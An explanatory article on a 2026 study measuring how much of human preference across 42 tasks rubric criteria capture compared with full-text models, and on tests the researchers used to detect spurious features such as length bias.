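A rubric can leave out things that people care about but find hard to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much rubrics miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, covering 42 tasks in seven fields. The tasks include predicting which jokes get upvoted, which papers win prizes and which code changes a project accepts.

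For each task, they compared a model that sees only scores on a list of criteria with one that also learns directly from the full texts. Computer programs and language models scored the criteria, which came from automated searches and existing rubrics. The measure of success was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, where 0.5 is guessing. The share of the preference that the criteria capture is then

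(criteria score − 0.5)/(full-text score − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full-text model 0.792, so the criteria captured 57% of what the full-text model could predict. The typical share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, though it was lower for some individual tasks, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. The criteria captured the largest share when experts had picked a few winners and the smallest when a community had voted.

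Better prompts, larger judges and longer searches for criteria did not close the gap. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remaining gap reflects tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state. No expert wrote a rubric specifically for the study, and such a rubric might have captured more.

The gap could also consist of spurious features, so the researchers searched for those. They used the intended-construct definition and three kinds of test:

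- Channel tests look for signals from outside the text, such as the time when someone posted it. One version scrambles the words and checks whether the model can still predict the outcome.
- Path tests look for features that matter only because they accompany something else. First-person stories may get more votes only because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and votes, so the researchers compare stories within a genre.
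- An audit asks a language model whether a feature reflects how the item was collected, selected or presented instead of the quality of the work.

The tests found every artificial feature the researchers planted, such as a footnote mark that appeared in 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones. This was an easy case, because nobody would argue that a footnote mark makes a joke funnier.

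A shared liking for length would be much harder to identify as a bias. Length is part of the text, so a channel test would not exclude it. If people react to length itself, its effect would persist in comparisons within a genre or topic, so a path test would not exclude it either. That leaves the audit, which again relies on a language model's idea of quality.

How much of the preference seems impossible to articulate also depends on which features the researchers class as spurious. For the short stories, the full-text score fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as they controlled for more spurious features, while the score for the criteria stayed at about 0.67. The remaining gap could still contain shared biases, since the full-text model learns whatever predicts people's choices. These biases are hard to check for because nobody has described what is in the gap.

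Replacing human choices with a rubric would avoid those biases but also lose real preferences. When the full-text model and the criteria model disagreed about which paper would be cited more, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often. A commissioner who can't fully describe a good story may therefore do better to keep the human choices and state only what to ignore, for example "Do not reward length for its own sake."
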